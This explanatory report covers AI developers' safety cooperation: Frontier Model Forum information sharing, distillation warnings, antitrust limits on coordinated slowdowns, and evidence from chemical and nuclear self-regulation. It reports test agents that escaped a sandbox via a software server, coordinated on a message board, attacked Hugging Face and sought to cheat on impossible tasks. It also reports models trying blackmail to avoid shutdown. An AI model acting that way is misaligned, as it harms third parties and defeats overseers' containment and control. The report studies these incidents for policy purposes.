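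The Forum takes part only in voluntary sharing between companies. At a workshop held by NIST, the American standards agency, two days after the brief appeared, it stated on a slide that it was "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". It argues that mixing sharing with mandatory reporting would damage both. If a candid message to a rival could count as evidence that the sender should have notified a regulator, companies would send fewer of them. The Forum also wants reporting laws to cover only clearly defined, serious incidents and to leave near misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels.

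This argument is sensible, and aviation has kept some confidential reporting of near misses separate from enforcement for decades. But the companies that fund the Forum would also benefit from having to report fewer events. Leaving early signs to voluntary channels works only if companies report them, and a regulator who accepted the Forum's advice couldn't check whether they did, because the channel is secret.

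### The comparison with cybersecurity

Other industries have long exchanged warnings about hackers. In 1998 the American government encouraged industries that run critical services to set up information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, and banks opened one of the first in 1999. A bank that suffers an attack can send its centre the address of the attacker's server or a digital fingerprint of the malicious file. Staff check the information, remove the bank's name if the bank prefers, and pass the rest on to other members. Each message carries labels showing how widely recipients may share it. Other banks can often load the data directly into their security software and block the same attacker within hours.

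The Forum's channel is most like this when the danger comes from outside the companies. A hacker who attacks one AI company may well attack another, and a jailbreak that works on one model often works on its competitors. Meserole told Congress that the channel complements the existing centres and advised policymakers to strengthen such arrangements before building new ones.

An anonymous warning at the banking centre could have come from almost any of its thousands of members. The Forum has only six, however, so if one company anonymously describes a dangerous new model, the other five can probably guess whose it is. In so small a group, it should also be fairly easy to notice a company that receives warnings without sharing any.

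The larger difference is that an AI company reporting a capability of concern has to admit to a hazard in its own product, which it may be about to sell, whereas a bank reporting an attack is the victim of a crime. Banks' experience therefore offers less reassurance that AI companies will share these reports.

### Warnings about copied models

The best-documented use of the Forum's channel concerns a threat to the members' business. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange information about adversarial distillation (the story ran in Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*). In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model picks up many of the older one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Companies legitimately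 distill their own models, but distillation is adversarial when someone does it to a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. In February Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities in this way. Each company sees only the requests sent to its own models. If it recognises a suspicious pattern of accounts and requests, it can describe the pattern to its rivals, who can check whether they have the same customers.

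The companies' safety argument for this, as Meserole explained to Congress, is that a distilled model inherits the original's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then publishes the weights, anyone can use those abilities for an attack, and no company can cut them off. But distillation also costs the American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit, a person familiar with US officials' estimates told Bloomberg. The three laboratories had not shown how much of China's progress depended on copying, so the size of both problems is uncertain.

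Distillation fits the Forum's categories if "unauthorised access" includes paying customers who break the terms of service. The agreement's nine permitted uses all concern safety and security, and blocking someone from copying a model serves those aims but also protects sales. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies choose what to share for safety and security or for commercial reasons.

Companies may well share warnings about copiers more readily than other warnings. When a company warns its rivals about a copier and they block it, the sender gains too, because the copier has fewer models to learn from and will be a weaker competitor. A company that tells rivals its own agents escaped from a test takes the legal risk while others get most of the benefit, which is the same problem that kept companies from reporting to the AI Incident Database. It may also reveal what its unreleased models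 can do. The Forum concedes in the May 2026 brief that sharing declines quickly if companies expect it to bring regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

The public evidence fits this expectation. The specific examples that the Forum or a member has confirmed are published jailbreaks, reports on malicious users and distillation, and none is a private admission that a member's own precautions had failed. This evidence is weak, though, because a company would most want to keep such an admission secret, and the Forum would not be free to announce it. The companies share a commercial interest in preventing distillation, but according to Bloomberg's sources, even their exchange on that subject remained limited because they were unsure what competition law allowed.

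### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, a member of the Forum, had a serious failure that other developers needed to know about. AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to test the limits of their ability. It ran them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment without direct internet access, but they could still download software through an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory. The agents began leaving one another messages on that server, then found flaws in it that let them reach the internet.

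Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both independent organisations, went to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat.

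The Forum's agreement seems to cover such a case. Its listed capabilities of concern include offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy, and the flaws in Artifactory might have endangered any developer that used it in the same way. At OpenAI, the controls that failed were those on the environment where a model runs. The Forum had even published advice on the security of AI agents on 3 June. Meserole summarised it to Congress the next day, saying that a model can fail unpredictably but that firm controls on its environment can contain the damage.

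The table shows what OpenAI knew and whom it told, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Whom OpenAI told |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nobody outside that OpenAI mentions |
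| 27 June | Staff traced an alert to the agents' activity and let the test continue | Nobody outside that OpenAI mentions |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the server; they rebuilt it and resumed testing | JFrog, about a flaw in its software |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face | Nobody; OpenAI had not noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it | Nobody; OpenAI had not made the connection |
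| 20 July | OpenAI connected its own agents with the attack | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI published a first account | Everyone |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its full report | Everyone |

OpenAI also notified the owners of other services that its agents had used, and it presented some findings at Black Hat, a security conference. It did not say in its first statement, OpenAI (2026), or in its later accounts that it had privately warned Anthropic, Google or any other developer, and it did not mention the Forum. Wijk and colleagues cannot establish whether it gave such a warning, because OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were outside the scope of their work. The public record contains no evidence that other developers learned of OpenAI's part in the attack before the public did.

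They may have learned sooner. A message through the Forum would have been confidential, so its absence from a public report proves little. But OpenAI named its outside security advisers, the software supplier and several affected services, and it had good reason to mention any warning to fellow developers through the Forum, since that would have made it look more responsible. More likely, OpenAI sent no private warning before 21 July, or none it thought worth mentioning.

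An early warning from OpenAI might have helped rival developers find similar behaviour in their own tests, but it could not have protected Hugging Face, because only OpenAI could have stopped its agents. JFrog could protect its customers from the flaws in its software by fixing them, but the fixes would not have told customers about the message board. The agents first built the board without exploiting any flaw, using login details that OpenAI had given them for downloading software. Only OpenAI could have warned other developers to look for this. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, Anthropic separately disclosed its own security incidents at about the same time.

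Even within OpenAI, some staff had seen the message board in late May, about eight weeks before the public announcement, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not realize that it existed or why it mattered. OpenAI could hardly have warned other developers about something its own leaders did not understand. It has since written clearer rules on when staff must raise an alarm, who can stop a test, and notifying affected parties. OpenAI does not say whether affected parties include other developers, who could be at risk from the same kind of failure even if this one did not harm them.

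After the announcement, people outside OpenAI had to ask for details in public. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI developer Thinking Machines, had called on OpenAI to publish a detailed transcript. He wanted to know, among other things, whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking. His questions show that a competent rival with a direct interest in the answer had no better way to get it than a post on social media. Thinking Machines does not belong to the Forum, however, so they do not show that its members were equally uninformed. OpenAI published its full report about five weeks later.

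On 30 July a group of policy and safety organisations asked the American government to investigate the OpenAI security incident. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI policy leaders urge Trump administration to investigate OpenAI security incident*, they asked, among other things, whether the existing reporting mechanisms had been adequate. METR has recommended independent investigations into why AI agents misbehave. A full investigation might take months, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* noted that a narrower first inquiry could give other parties the basic facts sooner.

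Even independent investigators depend on the goodwill of the company they investigate. OpenAI could remove non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report, although they stated that they had disclosed any redactions important to their conclusions. They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their findings. If experienced investigators feel that pressure, a competitor that wants to keep receiving warnings through the Forum will presumably feel it too.

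### Direct tests between OpenAI and Anthropic

Two companies can also share safety findings without a consortium. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other was already selling, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

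Each company found weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including some about biological weapons. It thought o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

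Some findings embarrassed the company that reported them as well as its rivals. Every model Anthropic studied, including its own, sometimes tried blackmail in contrived situations where this could prevent the model from being shut down.

Outsiders can read these results, see which models they concern and dispute the methods, which they cannot do with the Forum's exchanges. The two companies also did not need to wait for four others to agree. But each company chose tests it had developed mainly for its own models, so the results do not support a simple ranking. The exercise was a pilot, and neither company had to repeat it or fix what the other found. Published results also have to leave out the most dangerous details, such as a jailbreak that still works, which are better shared through a private channel.

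A repeat of the exercise in 2026 would probably have missed the danger that led to the Hugging Face attack. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. OpenAI later found that, in the same evaluation, its agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. A rival testing the public product might therefore have seen very little of the danger. To see it, the rival would have needed access to the unreleased model without those protections, which would also have shown how far OpenAI had got.

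## What competition law allows rivals to agree

Most of what AI consortia do is legal. Competition law forbids rivals to make agreements that restrain competition, and publishing a guide to testing or warning a competitor about a jailbreak rarely does that. Companies risk breaking the law when they agree on what they will sell or when they will sell it. In September 2026 the heads of several large developers said in public that AI should advance more slowly, and six days later some of their customers sued.

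### The American and European rules

The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little. For example, a baker who promises a hotel all of Monday's bread can't sell it to anyone else. The Supreme Court therefore reads the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that decides on its own to produce less, or to wait a year, does not break it.

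Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", without considering the companies' reasons. They usually treat price fixing, dividing up customers and jointly limiting output this way because these practices rarely do any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. For example, if two carmakers designed a crash test together, a court would consider whether buyers ended up with better cars or just fewer to choose from. But the carmakers could not defend an agreement to build fewer cars by arguing that it would reduce crashes.

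Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. If an agreement is harmful by its nature, the European Commission does not have to prove that it harmed anyone. The article's examples include agreements that limit or control technical development, and an agreement between companies to slow AI development fits that description fairly closely.

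European law lets companies defend an agreement by proving that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves some competition in place. An agreement to slow development would be awkward to defend as technical progress. Developers could argue that safer AI is progress and that preventing a disaster benefits their customers along with everyone else, but no court seems to have considered this argument.

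In the United States, the Justice Department can bring criminal charges against companies that break these rules, customers can sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government objects. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

Hua and Belfield, in *AI & Antitrust* (2021), studied cooperation between AI developers mainly under European law. They found some tension between such cooperation and competition law, but thought companies could reduce much of it by designing their cooperation carefully. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) took a similar view of American law.

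### The guidelines that the agencies withdrew

In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, issued guidelines for American companies on working with competitors. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a July 2026 article, reports that Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, blamed the withdrawal on "spite and resentment". The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and took comments until May. They had issued no replacement by July, and experts were still asking for guidance in November.

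The old guidelines might not have helped AI developers much. They set out "safety zones" in which the agencies would presume that a collaboration was lawful. One zone covered companies that together held no more than 20% of a market, and another covered joint research if at least three independent rivals could do comparable work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* says that frontier developers, which are few and large, probably would not fit either zone.

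The guidelines' general method would have been more useful. If companies collaborated in a way that made them more efficient, the agencies would apply the rule of reason to any restriction the project reasonably needed, even a kind they normally condemned outright. A company can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states how it would probably respond to a particular plan, but the letter does not bind customers or states.

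### Guidance, warnings and joint research

Voluntary guidance carries the least legal risk of anything a consortium can produce. Each company remains free to ignore it, so there is usually no agreement to restrain competition. The Partnership on AI's recommendations carry low legal risk for this reason, but the freedom to ignore them also makes them weak as a safety measure.

Guidance can still go too far if it tells members how to compete. An American engineering society's code of ethics once forbade members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence as a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Advice on how to test a model is very different from such a ban, though a rule that made it unethical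 to release a model before a rival had finished testing its own might be comparable.

Sharing threat data is only slightly riskier. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said companies were unlikely to break the law by exchanging technical details of cyberattacks, and in 2015 Congress exempted such exchanges from antitrust law. The same reasoning should apply to sharing most jailbreaks, because a competitor can't use a jailbreak to work out prices or launch dates. Mondaq's October 2026 analysis, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, describes discussions of model capabilities, release timing and investment in training as riskier.

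The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers jailbreaks as well as warnings about what unreleased models can do, which may reveal a developer's commercial plans. Under European law, rivals can commit a violation by revealing such plans at a single meeting. The Forum allows recipients to use warnings only for safety and security, which should reduce the legal risk, though a court would want to know whether they had complied.

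The members' exchange about distillation raises a different problem. Each company can decide for itself whether to block an account that a rival has reported, but two companies that agreed to block it would be jointly refusing to serve a customer who is also a competitor. In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on the exchange itself but told a conference that it was "something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

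The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research contracts, and companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. Two developers that designed a test for biological risk together would probably qualify. But the act does not cover agreements about what the participants sell, so it would not protect a promise to hold back any model that failed the test.

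### Common tests and refusals to deal

A common test can keep a product off the market. As *The “Safety” Cartel* points out, a company that helps decide what counts as a pass has some influence over when its competitors can sell.

Other industries have abused this power. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with people they had recruited to vote against plastic pipe. The worry that plastic would give off toxic fumes in a fire had some scientific basis, but the steel companies won through recruited votes rather than evidence. The Supreme Court ruled against the leading company in 1988.

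Companies can also agree on a standard that is too low. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after German carmakers had used technical meetings to agree, in effect, not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology to do so. An AI consortium should therefore face much less legal risk if it sets a minimum that any member may exceed.

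American law gives some protection to organisations that write standards by consensus, if they are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. A body made up entirely of frontier developers might also struggle to show that it balanced different interests.

The risk grows if members use a test to shut out other companies. In a 1961 Supreme Court case, a manufacturer could not get the American Gas Association's seal of approval for its burner, and gas companies in the association would not supply gas for burners without the seal. The manufacturer claimed that the tests were not objective and that its competitors influenced them. The Court held that, if these claims were true, the arrangement was illegal outright. Later decisions have been more lenient toward groups that only choose their members, unless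 the group controls something that outsiders need to compete.

So the Forum can presumably turn away a company that fails its entry conditions. But three of its members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also rent out much of the computing power that smaller developers use. If they agreed not to rent it to any developer that had not passed the Forum's tests, they would be acting much as the gas companies did.

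Through the Project Glasswing consortium, Anthropic gives members exclusive access to a powerful model for finding security flaws in critical infrastructure. *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an argument published by ProMarket in April that this arrangement could break section 1. Anthropic has an obvious safety reason to restrict the model, since it could also help attackers, but companies outside the consortium have to look for flaws in their own systems without it.

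### Agreements to delay or limit models

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks that a coordinated pause, in which competing developers agree to delay or limit their models, may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns. A pause would be an agreement to limit output, which courts ordinarily condemn outright. To trust one another, the companies would want written promises, inspections and penalties for cheating, all of which would help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed.

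The most detailed proposal comes from Alaga and Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it, and other developers would stop work on similar models, until somebody had investigated the danger and put precautions in place. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to arrange this, and Felstead's assessment shows that whether competition law allows them depends heavily on who decides to stop.

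| Arrangement | Why a developer stops | Legal risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | It decides to, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | It has a contract with an auditor that tests every developer's models | Uncertain; objective tests help, but one company's failure still stops another's work |
| Pausing agreement | It has a contract with its competitors | High; a court might condemn the agreement outright |
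| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders it to | None, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring |

Felstead applies the same reasoning to OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious leader and help it instead. OpenAI could stop competing unilaterally, but it would presumably need the leader's consent to help, and the two would then have an agreement.

Even if a court applied the rule of reason to a pause, it might not count safety as a benefit, judging by the engineers' case. Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that began only after a failed test, because the dangers of frontier AI could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had bought nothing from the companies. But to test this argument, a company's lawyer would have to recommend years of litigation.

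### The calls for a joint slowdown in 2026

Anthropic raised the idea in June 2026, when it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories had signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

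On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that the slowdown should begin. Amodei worried that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and that a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not anyone else did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The last step was to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

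Amodei acknowledged that the second step was legally difficult. He wrote that the government did not have to join the companies' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The waiver sounds much narrower than the plan. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that Amodei also suggested companies might limit the computing power they used for training and their use of AI to improve AI. Those are limits on production, and a conversation about them could easily turn into an agreement.

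Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that his company did not believe it had to wait for an exemption or a new law. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Lehane compared the talks to the way airlines cooperate, Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*. The talks seem to have been about safety work, not a joint slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

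American officials were unenthusiastic about an exemption. Ferguson said that combining regulation with one "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use the two to keep out new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who had taken charge of the Justice Department's antitrust work, was more encouraging. On 17 September he said the department was considering whether to update the 2014 advice on cyberattacks to cover threats from AI. He also offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern, but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The department does not appear to have issued the update.

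By October, AI companies were evidently more willing to seek an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that they had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad one that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly through the public statements of 12 September, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. The Associated Press reported that the complaint traces the alleged coordination to the July statement (Huamani, 2026).

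The subscribers may have trouble proving an agreement. The Supreme Court decided in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough without facts that plausibly suggest they agreed on it. Three words of support from Musk are weak evidence of a deal. American law also generally allows companies to lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition, and the July statement was addressed to the government. The subscribers would then have to show that they had lost something, which may be difficult if the models kept improving.

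Still, the suit is not absurd. Competitors can make an illegal agreement in public, and a plaintiff's lawyer would probably ask for records of the private talks that Lehane described. The court seems not to have ruled by early December, which would be normal for a class action less than three months old.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came eleven days after the suit. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the six signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards. The president's approval does not legalize everything they might discuss at those meetings. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies for fixing prices, although the companies argued that government officials knew of and approved the scheme. The Court held that only Congress could have given them immunity.

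Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Someone familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the exemption had gone into the annual defence bill. It covers mostly the same topics as the Forum's existing agreement and would not let companies agree to slow AI development.

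The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) asked competition experts whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. Of the seven experts it quoted, only one was open to an exemption. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another worried about asking judges to weigh safety against competition, because the Supreme Court's *Professional Engineers* decision may forbid it and the agencies have no expertise in it.

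### Slowing down alone

A developer can avoid most of these competition-law problems by acting alone. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend). It continued smaller-scale research and decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

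The delay is easy to defend in court but may not achieve much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. On that estimate, Anthropic gives up at least two weeks for every day the world gains. The figure comes from a model and could be well off, but one would expect a small effect when competitors keep going and Anthropic continues much of its research.

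The delay would matter more if other companies followed. Amodei thinks they often do, and gives recruitment as an example. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is ordinary competition for staff, so it raises no legal difficulty. It probably works better for practices that are easy to copy than for a six-week delay. In Gan's model of the race, when one laboratory slowed down, its rivals also slowed down, but by less.

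A company acting alone also has to be careful about how it invites others to follow. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had offered its only rival an end to their price war during a conference call with investors. The FTC did not need to show that the rival had accepted. Anthropic also made a public offer to competitors in June, when it said it would slow down if others did, although its offer concerned safety instead of prices. The FTC has not suggested that Anthropic broke the law.

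### Whether the law is an obstacle or an excuse

Some critics think AI companies are using competition law as an excuse. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposals would protect Anthropic and other large companies from newcomers that could not afford to comply.

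The critics are mostly right that ordinary safety work doesn't need an exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results, and no agency seems to have objected. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, says the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. The competition lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies can cooperate more than the argument over a waiver suggests. A company unsure whether a planned exchange was legal could have asked for a business review letter, or at least accepted Woodward's offer of a meeting.

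But the companies' caution may be sincere. An official's friendly remark does not bind a judge, and it did not stop the subscribers from suing. A company's lawyers get little credit for approving a useful exchange and a lot of blame if it leads to a lawsuit. Their caution probably does the most harm to warnings about new capabilities, which are valuable to other developers and also close to commercial secrets. Official guidance with worked examples would help, and the agencies could write it without waiting for Congress.

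A joint slowdown is different because the law is a real obstacle to it. The agencies could promise not to sue over one, but customers and state governments could still sue. The president has a somewhat stronger power under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence in court for taking part in certain government-sponsored voluntary agreements. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies, but it is unclear whether the Act could cover an AI slowdown.

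The more reliable solution is a law that requires every frontier developer in the country to slow down. The companies would not need to agree with one another, and the law would also bind any company that refused to cooperate. Amodei made the second point in September, when he called regulation the most effective method of pacing, and by November he was proposing legislation that included speed limits on self-improving AI.

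## Whether voluntary bodies change what their members do

A company that joins a consortium and behaves well might have behaved well anyway. To find out whether membership made the difference, researchers need a record of members' conduct beyond what companies choose to disclose, and similar companies that did not join to compare them with. Nobody has both for AI, but both were available for the American chemical industry in the 1990s, and economists have used them to test Responsible Care, a voluntary programme.

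### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. According to King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the industry's polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived near a plant. Careful companies therefore suffered for the mistakes of careless ones. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, adopted the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership.

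The programme had ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 practices. The codes required companies to have certain practices in place but set no targets for results. For instance, a member had to keep reducing its waste, but the code set no amount, so a company could in theory comply by using less office paper. Each member graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the form. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

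King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the Toxics Release Inventory, a government database to which American factories must report their toxic chemical releases. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

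The companies that joined were larger and better known than those that didn't, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. This makes a simple comparison of members with non-members misleading. Members might look bad because dirty companies joined, even if the programme was helping them. They might also seem to improve quickly without any help from the programme, because dirty companies still had cheap improvements to make.

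King and Lenox tried to get around this by comparing how fast companies improved, after adjusting for how dirty, large and well known they were to begin with. Members improved more slowly than non-members. In a stricter test, which compared each company only with itself at other times, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But few companies joined or left after 1990, so that test had little data to draw on. The results give no sign that Responsible Care helped its members cut pollution, and only weak evidence that it held them back.

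The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. A member's claim to have cut its emissions could therefore have been true without showing that the programme worked.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt better with the tendency of dirty companies to join. They studied 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. When a company joins Responsible Care, all its plants join, even if its reasons for joining concern only some of them. Suppose Dow Chemical joins partly because officials in New Jersey put pressure on it over a plant there. Its plant in Louisiana joins too, although nothing about Louisiana has changed. If plants in this position then pollute more or less than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is the most likely reason. This method works only for companies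 with several plants, so the researchers also ran a version for all companies, based partly on whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

The 2013 paper "Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?" found that chemical plants in the voluntary Responsible Care programme released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside it. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so joining offset roughly four years of reductions.

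The method assumes that events in New Jersey affect the Louisiana plant only through the programme. If Dow learned cleaner techniques in New Jersey and used them in Louisiana, the programme would look better than it was, so this can't explain a bad result. But a company with a troublesome plant in one state may also run its other plants badly, which would make the programme look worse than it was. The size of the effect is also uncertain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, had a smaller sample and focused on pollution per employee. It found no reduction on average, and only some versions of the analysis showed an increase, of 7 to 9%.

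Joining an environmental programme could lead a company to pollute more. King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen". Campaigners and officials who cannot see inside a plant may treat membership as a sign of good conduct and put pressure on other companies instead. If so, a voluntary body without checks can be worse than having no such body.

The same two economists found that Responsible Care did much better at reducing accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that it prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants, so the true figure could be much lower, but both methods found a reduction.

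The difference between pollution and accidents probably depends on who is harmed. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, so a manager who learns how to prevent one has good reason to do it. Routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, a voluntary body can spread useful knowledge among companies that already want to use it, but can't get them to do things that mainly benefit other people. In AI, fixing a jailbreak that a rival has reported is more like preventing an explosion, and delaying a profitable model is more like cutting pollution.

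The chemical industry eventually accepted outside checks. In 2002 its trade association answered the criticism by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory for all members in 2005 (*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme, and he cites a government report in support. King and Lenox could do that research only because the law already required factories to report their emissions.

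### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The usual example of a voluntary body that worked is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. The American companies that ran nuclear plants set it up in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March, and all of them joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's account of INPO, takes its title from the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power in the United States, even for companies that had done nothing wrong.

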